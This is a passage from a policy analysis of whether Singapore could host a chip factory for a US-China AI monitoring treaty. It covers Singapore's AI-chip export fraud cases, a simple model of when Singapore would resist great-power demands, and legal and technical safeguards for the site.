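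In February 2026 police found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, returned her passport and let her leave. Singapore then barred her from coming back. American officials have suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, but nobody has established that she did. The ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

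The ministry publicly blamed some of the difficulty on poor American help. It said Super Micro had given only limited cooperation and that Singapore had raised this with US officials in July 2025. Singapore then asked the US Department of Justice and the FBI for help several more times but received little. Berita Harian's *MHA*, a report in Malay, directly links the lack of evidence against Huang to the limited information from the United States and other countries.

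The American investigators may have had reasons to withhold evidence. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least US$2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, and sharing documents could have complicated that case. The reports identify the buyer only as an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, so the case can't be counted as another one against a Singaporean firm.

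US authorities confirmed in November 2026 that they were criminally investigating Megaspeed but disclosed no charges. One of the company's directors told the press that it had cooperated with the US inspection and hired a US law firm to check its compliance. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* reports that China accused the US of inventing spy stories to justify a technology blockade.

### More paperwork for traders

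Singapore responded to these cases mainly by asking companies for more information. On 4 April 2025 the trade ministry and the customs service advised companies to screen customers and end users and watch for warning signs such as strange shipping routes. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) threatened action against companies that used fraud to evade the foreign controls that applied to them. The advisory did not create a new offence or tell companies that Singapore would enforce American rules.

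A second, more specific notice in October told traders to give the brand, model, manufacturer and ultimate use of goods when they apply for permits. Singapore Customs' *Advisory* (2025) said fuller descriptions would give officials a better view of the cargo passing through. A dishonest trader can still lie on the form, but a false model number leaves more evidence than a vague description such as "computer parts".

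Compliance has been uneven. In The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a PwC customs specialist described past enforcement in Singapore and neighbouring countries as relatively inconsistent. Some companies assumed they had no problems until a customs officer stopped their goods. PwC sells compliance advice, but the official notices suggest that the authorities saw a similar problem.

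Despite these efforts, the American licence rule of November 2026 applied to Singapore. The day after the rule was announced, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls. Both praised their agencies' record of cooperation, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The US government evidently regards Singapore as both a helpful partner and a risky destination.

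### Independent enforcement or American pressure?

Singapore's government insists that it acted independently. Its best evidence is the anonymous tip and the lack of any American request in the server case. The Megaspeed dates also support its claim, if the ministry is right that it began investigating four months before it knew of American interest. An investigation run on Washington's behalf would probably have received more help from American agencies. Singapore also returned Huang's passport while the US investigation was still open.

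The timing, however, suggests that Singapore was responding to American attention. The alleged fraud began in November 2023, but the raids came in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's launch and the first reports of a US investigation involving Singapore. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025), a law-firm summary, notes that the arrests followed media reports about intermediaries in Singapore. American lawmakers were also naming Singapore as a possible route for smuggled chips. In November 2026 the charges against Shi and the ministry's statement about Huang came within days of each other, during another burst of American attention.

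Singapore also had a strong reason to satisfy Washington without being asked, because it wanted to keep buying advanced chips. A US rule then under review would have capped how many it could import. Tan told parliament that acting against deceptive companies was in the national interest partly because Singapore needed access to leading technology.

Shanmugam did not say when the tip came. If it came before DeepSeek's launch, police may already have been following it up when the story broke, but if it came afterwards, the publicity probably prompted the tip.

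The two explanations are compatible. Singapore most likely made its own decision to investigate, under a law it had passed for other reasons, and American concern made the case more urgent. The case kept growing through 2026, which suggests Singapore was doing more than trying to calm Washington, since charging four companies and freezing a mansion would have been enough for that. A vigorous prosecution that helped China and annoyed the United States would be better evidence of independence, but the cases since 2025 include no clear example.

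### What this means for guarding a treaty fab

Singapore's investigators have skills that would help protect a treaty fab. In the server case, they traced money through company accounts, examined dozens of devices and followed the goods from one buyer to the next. They also pursued executives and companies, including Singaporean ones, not just the junior staff who handled the paperwork. If a manager at a treaty fab took a bribe to let someone swap chips, police would probably know how to find the payment.

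Discovering the crime might be harder. The alleged server fraud had lasted about 15 months before the raids, and it took a tip to expose it. Someone could put an altered treaty chip into service in much less time. Ordinary policing would often come too late, so the fab would depend on its inspectors and on employees having a safe way to report wrongdoing.

Investigators would also need evidence from abroad. Shanmugam said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", and the Megaspeed investigation shows how much that can matter. A treaty could require the United States and China to hand over purchase records, engineers' messages and suspect chips by a fixed deadline, and let an international body report a refusal. Without such a duty, a government whose own agents had tampered with a chip could ignore Singapore's request for evidence.

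The fraud law would cover some of the likely offences. An employee who falsely certified a batch of chips to a customer or a testing company could probably be charged under section 424B. But the section's abuse-of-position provision protects only another person's financial interests, so the section might not cover an engineer who secretly changed a mask without making a false statement or causing a financial loss. Singapore would do better to pass a specific law against tampering with treaty chips, their designs and their keys.

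Singapore could also put treaty chips on its list of strategic goods if they met the definition of dual-use goods. Customs officers could then require a permit for every shipment and prosecute anyone who moved chips without one. The same power would let the government delay chips it had promised to deliver, so the treaty would need to require prompt permits for approved shipments.

The Megaspeed inspection is an encouraging precedent. Singapore let American officials examine a company on its territory, with local police present, and Wong has offered to facilitate more such checks. No comparable visit by Chinese export-control officials has been publicly reported. Chinese negotiators would want the same access in practice, with the same cooperation from Singaporean police.

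None of this required Singapore to obstruct a great power. Singapore and the United States both wanted to stop companies from lying about servers, and the reports mention no Chinese demand to release Li Ming or drop the case. Singapore came closest to doing so when it returned Huang's passport while American investigators were still interested in her, but there is no public evidence that Washington had asked Singapore to keep her there.

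## Could Singapore resist pressure over a treaty chip factory?

Singapore would probably refuse an open demand to close a treaty fab or expel one side's inspectors, unless the threat behind it was very severe. Its response to a secret demand, such as letting an intelligence agency alter a few chips, is harder to predict because the other power might never find out. The treaty's parties could therefore gain more by making secret concessions easy to detect than by looking for a host more willing to resist pressure. Wherever they built the fab, the United States could still withdraw the tools the fab needs, and either power could still leave the treaty.

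### Five demands a power might make

| Demand | Is Singapore's consent needed? | Would the rival notice? | What would the treaty lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop production | No, if the power can withdraw tools or give orders to the factory's owner | Yes, within days | New and replacement chips |
| Alter the chips | Not always, since an agent or a bribed employee could do it | Probably, if there were thousands; probably not, if there was one | Truthful reports, or the secrecy of the AI models passing through |
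| Hand over keys | Only if people in Singapore can get at the keys | Probably not | The ability to tell real reports from forged ones |
| Divert chips | Usually, though an employee could steal a few | Only if someone checks every chip against the records | Control over who holds genuine chips |
| Exclude inspectors | Yes, because Singapore controls its borders and police | Yes, the same day | Confidence in every chip made afterwards |

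A power that wanted to cheat would need the treaty to keep working, so it would have little reason to close the fab or throw out inspectors. It would instead quietly ask for altered chips, stolen chips or keys. Closing the fab or excluding inspectors makes more sense for a government that wants to end the treaty or gain leverage in another dispute.

If production stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep reporting. The treaty would weaken gradually as those chips failed and companies built data centres without them. If the treaty banned unmonitored AI accelerators, a stoppage would also delay new data centres, which would hurt the country building fastest the most. Washington could stop production by itself, but it might prefer Singapore to suspend a safety permit, because that would look less like an American breach.

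Singapore's government could give in to pressure without altering a chip itself, by letting foreign agents into the packaging plant or telling the police to ignore an employee who had taken a bribe. Aarne and Petrie think secretly developing a forbidden model would take many altered chips. Even a few could let someone break rules on deploying a finished model or training it further, though only on a small scale.

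The demand for keys is the easiest to defeat in advance. If each chip generates its own private key, nobody in Singapore has a copy to hand over. The key that certifies a chip as genuine and the key that approves software updates would still need protection. The parties could require a signature from each bloc for either task and keep all the signing keys outside Singapore. Singapore could then truthfully tell either power that it was unable to comply.

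Diversion could mean sending chips to an intelligence agency so it can practise breaking their security, or holding back a shipment meant for the rival. Theft might be easy to hide among the factory's rejects. The illustrative order of 5 million working chips would also produce more than 500,000 faulty ones, so a few dozen good chips recorded as faulty would be hard to notice. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest keeping a register of finished devices and making random visits to check that the registered owners still have them.

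Singapore could keep inspectors out by delaying their work passes, without expelling anyone. A week has 168 hours, so each bloc would need at least five people working 40-hour weeks to keep one inspector on site at all times. If Singapore delayed passes for two of one bloc's replacements, some shifts would have no inspector from that bloc. The treaty could remove most of the incentive for this by rejecting any chip made while either bloc's inspector was absent.

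### When would Singapore refuse?

The following model is an original simplification, not a published result, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose one power privately threatens to punish Singapore unless it grants one of the five demands. Singapore's decision depends on five quantities:

- q is the chance that the power carries out its threat if Singapore refuses.
- C is the harm the threat would do.
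- r is the chance that the rival discovers that Singapore yielded.
- V is the value of the reputation Singapore would then lose.
- D is the harm the rival would do in retaliation.

Refusing costs Singapore qC on average, and yielding costs r(V + D). Singapore therefore refuses when

qC < r(V + D).

C, V and D can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one. With q = 0.5, C = 10, V = 2 and D = 10, Singapore loses 5 by refusing and 12r by yielding. It refuses only if r is greater than 5/12, or about 0.42. The table shows how this threshold moves when one number changes.

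| Change to the example | Singapore refuses if r is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| The power is certain to carry out its threat (q = 1) | 0.83 |
| Singapore values its reputation five times as much (V = 10) | 0.25 |
| The threat is three times as harmful (C = 30) | Never refuses |
| The rival would not retaliate (D = 0) | Never refuses |

With the numbers in the last row, Singapore refuses only because it also fears the rival, so relying on reputation alone would be risky. If both powers could do it equal harm, and that harm was much greater than the loss of reputation, Singapore would refuse roughly when discovery was more likely than punishment (r > q).

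Detection can matter more than resolve because r, the chance of discovery, multiplies everything that Singapore stands to lose by yielding. If r were only 0.1, Singapore would refuse only if it valued its reputation at more than 40, twenty times the figure in the example. Raising r above 0.42 would also lead it to refuse, without changing what its leaders care about. Governments can also test detection in advance, with the trial attacks that Aarne and Petrie propose, but they can't test how a future prime minister would respond to pressure.

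Whether Singapore would yield also depends on the type of tampering. In the earlier example of 1,250 chips altered to hide a training run, sampling had a 71% chance of including at least one of them. If inspectors recognised that chip and traced it to Singapore, the average loss from yielding would be 8.5, compared with 5 from refusing, so the government would refuse. If an attacker altered only one chip to steal a model, the chance of sampling it would be 0.1% and the average loss from yielding would be 0.012, so the same government would agree to help.

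A secret could also come out without an inspection, if an employee talked or a spy defected. If the chance of exposure is 10% each year, it is 41% over five years and 47% over six. That would be enough to change the decision in the example, although leaders may worry less about a scandal that breaks after they leave office.

Singapore would also need a way to prove its innocence, because the risk of being wrongly blamed would give it less reason to refuse a demand. If it refused but still had a 10% chance of being blamed and suffering the full loss, r would have to exceed 0.52. Good records would help, as would a way for the two powers to discuss an accusation before acting on it. They discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA.

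### Where the model fails

The model assumes that Singapore has a decision to make. But if the United States withdraws engineers and software, production may stop whatever Singapore decides, because refusing to cooperate would not get the machines repaired.

It also assumes that both powers want to stay in the treaty. Aarne and Petrie have a separate model of that choice, in which two powers either keep an AI agreement or secretly break it. Keeping it is worth 1 to each power. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth U, and losing it is worth nothing. The race has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe for both, and w is the chance that the first to cheat would win if there was no catastrophe. Cheating is unattractive when

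U(1 − p)w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56. Aarne and Petrie argue that fast detection keeps w close to 0.5, because the other side can respond before the cheater builds a lead. An altered treaty chip would delay detection, making cheating more attractive. But a government that was confident of winning anyway might leave the agreement, and Singapore could not keep it in. These figures probably make agreements look a little too stable, since the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a more realistic assumption would make cheating more tempting in some cases.

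Singapore would also have less reason to resist one power's pressure if the other had already decided to leave the treaty. For example, Chinese leaders who had decided to leave would have less reason to retaliate against Singapore for a concession to Washington.

Singapore would find pressure hardest to resist during a war. Ng warns that the great powers' demands may then all come at once. In the same week, the United States might ask Singapore to stop exporting chips to China, remove Chinese inspectors and open its bases to US forces. Singapore would have to decide which requests to refuse, and it might give up the treaty fab to protect something it valued more.

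### The argument for Singapore's credibility

Singapore's leaders say that the country's prosperity depends on keeping its promises. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told a conference in October 2026 that Singapore has a fine location but that everything else depends on trust. He said that money would leave as soon as Singapore could no longer say no. According to Soha's *Mỹ đầu tư 27,5 tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese report based on the South China Morning Post's coverage, he also said that Singapore must be useful to both powers without becoming a puppet of either. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made trust a theme of his main annual speech in August. CNA's *NDR 2026* (2026) summarised the speech as presenting Singapore as a place that honours its commitments.

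Politicians everywhere say such things, but Singapore has more at stake than most countries. Foreign companies keep money, data and regional headquarters there partly because they expect the state to follow its own rules. If it secretly let one government tamper with equipment it had promised to protect, a bank or data-centre operator might wonder what else it had allowed. Singapore could lose far more than the treaty fab was worth, which would make V much higher than in the example.

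Both powers would also lose something by punishing Singapore. The United States was Singapore's largest source of foreign direct investment in 2025, with S$35.2 billion, according to the official figures in Soha's report. Chinese companies use the city to raise money and reach foreign customers. Severe measures would hurt some of these businesses, so each government has a reason to make threats without carrying them out. In CNA's *Some US-China bifurcation may be inevitable*, Wong says that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both of whom he had met in the previous week, understand Singapore's wish to do business with both sides. This is only his account of their views.

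Singapore's political system may help too. Terence Lee, writing for USIP, judges that Singapore probably has more freedom in foreign policy than most of Southeast Asia. The PAP has governed since 1959, holds more than two-thirds of parliament and has avoided open factional fights. A treaty host would have to behave consistently for decades, and in Singapore the party that signed the treaty would have a good chance of still being in office. Singapore's public record under pressure, especially in the armoured vehicles dispute, also suggests that it can withstand some punishment without reversing a policy.

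This argument depends on what kind of reputation Singapore would be protecting. Investors mainly want honest courts, stable taxes and safe property. If Singapore gave way to a great power over a military or intelligence matter, they might not conclude that contracts there were unsafe, since many would expect any small state to do the same. In that case V would be low, and Singapore's excellent commercial reputation would be weak evidence of how it would treat a secret request from an ally or a large neighbour.

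### The argument against it

American officials could put pressure on Singapore through its armed forces without making a public threat. They could delay spare parts, or places for Singaporean pilots at American training bases, and blame a shortage. Singapore's defence ministry would recognise the delay as pressure, but the rival and the public might not notice anything.

Singapore's recent promises to Washington could also provide an excuse for excluding Chinese inspectors. In the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call themselves "aligned partners". They include knowledge and the means of production among the sensitive technologies they intend to protect, and reaffirm their cooperation against "undue access, influence, or control". An American official could cite this wording against the inspections unless the treaty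 expressly authorised them. However, the declaration covers technologies essential to AI supply chains, and it is debatable whether an old manufacturing process qualifies.

The declaration's call for joint action against economic coercion might help Singapore if China cut off trade with it, because the other signatories could offer new markets or supplies. It would help little if the pressure came from the United States, which leads the group. Singapore may therefore find American threats harder to withstand than Chinese threats of the same size.

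China has economic influence over Singapore, and it also expects Singapore's sympathy. Balakrishnan said Chinese colleagues often tell him that Singaporeans ought to understand China better than anyone, given their shared language, culture and history. He takes them to mean that Singapore should agree with China. This expectation could make refusing China riskier, since Beijing might treat a refusal as a betrayal rather than an ordinary disagreement.

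Alexander Still makes a harsher case in *The Chinese threat to Singapore* (Engelsberg Ideas), arguing that Beijing extended its authority into Singapore when it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, and so undermined the city's claim to be a neutral and legally sovereign place to do business. He also cites reports that the order came from a national security commission chaired by Xi. If Chinese leaders treated a start-up's AI agent as a security matter, they would treat a treaty fab as one too.

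Still's account overstates China's reach, because Beijing got its way through people and operations in China, not by enforcing its order in Singapore. He also says Chinese investment in Singapore overtook American investment in 2025, which conflicts with the official figures in Soha's report. But he is right that registration in Singapore did not protect Manus, and the foreign staff of a treaty fab would be exposed in the same way.

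Singapore has few ways to retaliate. It could close its bases to American forces or restrict Chinese companies, but either step would damage its own security or economy. It would mostly have to rely on the threatening power's rival to deter threats. The treaty could partly protect Singapore by promising compensation. If the parties and other countries agreed to cover half of Singapore's losses when it was punished for obeying the treaty, C in the example would fall from 10 to 5, and Singapore would refuse whenever r was above 0.21. The payment would have to come from a fund that neither power could freeze.

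Concentrated political power would also make a secret concession easier, because a small group of ministers and officials could agree to one without persuading a coalition partner or an opposition-controlled committee. The USIP essay describes foreign policy as insulated from public pressure. This insulation helps the government resist a popular campaign for one side, but it also leaves fewer people able to discover or stop a private deal.

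Wong told reporters in November 2026 that Singapore would have room to act freely as long as the United States and China did not collide, and he did not expect them to. He also accepted that countries might have to choose between American and Chinese technology in some very advanced fields. A treaty chip would be made with an old process, but it would monitor the most advanced AI, so either power might make Singapore choose sides over it.

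### Legal immunity for the site

Singapore already has a law for protecting international organisations and their staff. Under the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1948), the president can grant privileges by order to an organisation whose members include Singapore and at least one other government. The president can also grant them to bodies on a short list attached to the Act, and a minister can add to the list by publishing a notice.

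A foundry such as UMC would not qualify, because it is a company. The treaty's parties would have to create an international organisation, with Singapore as a member, and give it control of the site. The Act would then allow three useful privileges:

- The organisation would be immune from lawsuits and court orders.
- Its archives and "premises occupied as offices" would be inviolable, like those of a foreign embassy.
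- Singapore's import and export restrictions would not apply to goods that the organisation itself shipped for its official use.

The wording would need care, because a chip factory is not obviously an office, and chips meant for other people's data centres may not count as for the organisation's official use. If the chips did count, Singapore Customs could not delay a delivery by withholding a permit, but American export law would still apply.

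Singapore Statutes Online's *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ICPO-INTERPOL) Order 2012* (2012) protects a whole complex belonging to Interpol, the international police organisation. No public officer may enter without the consent of Interpol's secretary general or the complex's executive director.

The other order covers the local innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The Government Gazette's *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Bank for International Settlements) Order 2020* (2020) bars the use of legal process to search, requisition or expropriate the bank's property, including property that someone else holds on the bank's instructions. A similar clause could cover treaty wafers while they were at a foundry, as long as they belonged to the treaty organisation or the foundry held them on its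 behalf.

The bank's order assumes consent to entry in a fire or other emergency. This is sensible for a chip factory, which uses toxic and flammable gases, but a false alarm could let officials in. The treaty could allow firefighters to enter at once and require a check of every wafer they might have reached. The order also forbids the bank from sheltering anyone from arrest, and a treaty factory would need the same rule.

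Immunity could get in the way of a criminal investigation. If police suspected that an employee had swapped chips, they would need permission to enter the fab and perhaps a waiver of the employee's immunity. At the bank, the general manager must waive a staff member's immunity if it impedes justice and the waiver would not harm the bank's interests. A treaty fab should not leave this decision to one person, because that person might come from the country behind the tampering. A panel with members from both blocs and Singapore could decide by majority vote.

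Singapore could also use section 5 of the Act as an excuse to exclude inspectors. It lets the president withdraw privileges from a country's nationals or representatives if that country does not give Singaporeans corresponding treatment. Singapore would have to promise not to use this power at the fab. The treaty should also spell out each inspector's privileges, because an order under the Act cannot give a person more than an international agreement requires. Those privileges should include a right to enter and stay in Singapore, because an inspector with immunity from arrest could still be refused a visa.

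A later government could cancel the order or ask parliament, where the PAP has a large majority, to change the Act. But it would have to act in public, which would give the rival time to react. Legal immunity would therefore be most useful against quiet interference by Singapore's own officials. It would not stop a foreign toolmaker from leaving or a foreign agent from bribing an employee.

### What the other remedies would solve

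The table compares legal immunity with five other remedies. The ratings for co-ownership, stockpiles and a second fab are based on reasoning, since there is no treaty fab to study.

| Remedy | Stop production | Alter the chips | Hand over keys | Divert chips | Exclude inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal immunity | Prevents seizure under Singaporean law only | No help | Keeps Singaporean officials out | Can speed chips through customs | Prevents arrest; entry needs a separate promise |
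| Co-ownership by both powers | Gives both something to lose, but risks deadlock | Little help | Little help | Lets both see the stock records | Gives both a stronger claim to be there |
| Inspectors from each | No help | Strong against large-scale tampering, weak against a single chip | Can watch the loading of keys, but may miss a copy | Strong, if they count every chip | Makes exclusion obvious |
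| Stockpile | Buys time | Allows longer testing | No help | Creates another store to guard | Buys time |
| Second fab elsewhere | Strong, unless both fabs need the same suppliers | No help | No help | No help | Lets production move |
| Paired chips | Makes it worse if the device needs both | Strong against false reports, weak against leaks | Attacker needs both chips' keys | Little help | Makes each side less dependent on inspectors |

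**Co-ownership.** If the United States and China each owned half the fab, closing it would destroy some of their own property, and excluding an inspector would mean keeping an owner out. Harack and colleagues point out that governments have pooled resources in areas close to their vital interests, as in the European Coal and Steel Community, and that such institutions usually give members enough information to check for misuse. But that community's members were becoming close partners, while the fab's owners would be rivals. Either owner could paralyse the fab by refusing to approve a budget or a manager. Singapore could hold a small share with a casting vote on routine matters, but it would then face pressure over its votes too.

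Inspectors do the most to raise r, because they can see tampering that no test of the finished chip would reveal. They would be most effective if any one of them could set aside a suspicious batch without asking permission. But a government could then stop production by having its inspector set aside every batch. A time limit would help, with each batch going back into use after, say, 30 days unless an independent laboratory found a fault.

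A large stockpile of finished chips would be cheap. By the earlier estimate, the wafers for a spare set of 5 million chips would cost about US$5 million, with packaging and testing costing extra. Holding every new chip for six months before use would also give inspectors longer to examine samples and employees longer to report wrongdoing.

Deciding where to keep the chips is harder. If they were stored in Singapore, the same threat could cut off both the factory and the stockpile. If they were stored in the United States or China, the government being monitored would have months to tamper with chips meant for its own data centres. Dividing the stockpile among several small sites under joint guard would spread the risk, but all the chips could still become worthless if someone found a flaw in their design.

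A few months' stockpile of spare parts might let a small line complete an order after foreign engineers had left, but only if the staff had already learned to fit and adjust the parts. Materials would also run short eventually, so the stockpile would only postpone the effects of a long embargo.

A second fab in another country would make threats against Singapore less useful, since closing one site would no longer cut off the supply. This works only if the second host and its fab don't depend on the same governments as Singapore and its fab. If both fabs relied on American machines, for example, both could stop in the same week. A second site would also need its own inspectors and guards, and would give an attacker another place to insert an altered chip. It would cost at least another US$110 million, based on the earlier, optimistic estimate.

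If every device contained two chips from separate makers, a power that got Singapore to alter one would still have to alter the other to the same effect. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise security costs from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, which they think would be tolerable. Duplication would not prevent theft of a model, because a chip could leak the model while still giving correct answers.

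Pairing would also change what Singapore needed to make. If the United States and China each made one chip of the pair, Singapore would only need to make the chip that compares the two results, which both countries would have to trust. This chip could be far simpler than a full treaty chip, because it would only check whether two short strings of characters were the same. Singapore could therefore make it with one of its older processes, whose features are easier for inspectors to image. It would still be a tempting target for tampering, since a comparison chip that always reported a match would conceal a false report by either of the paired chips.
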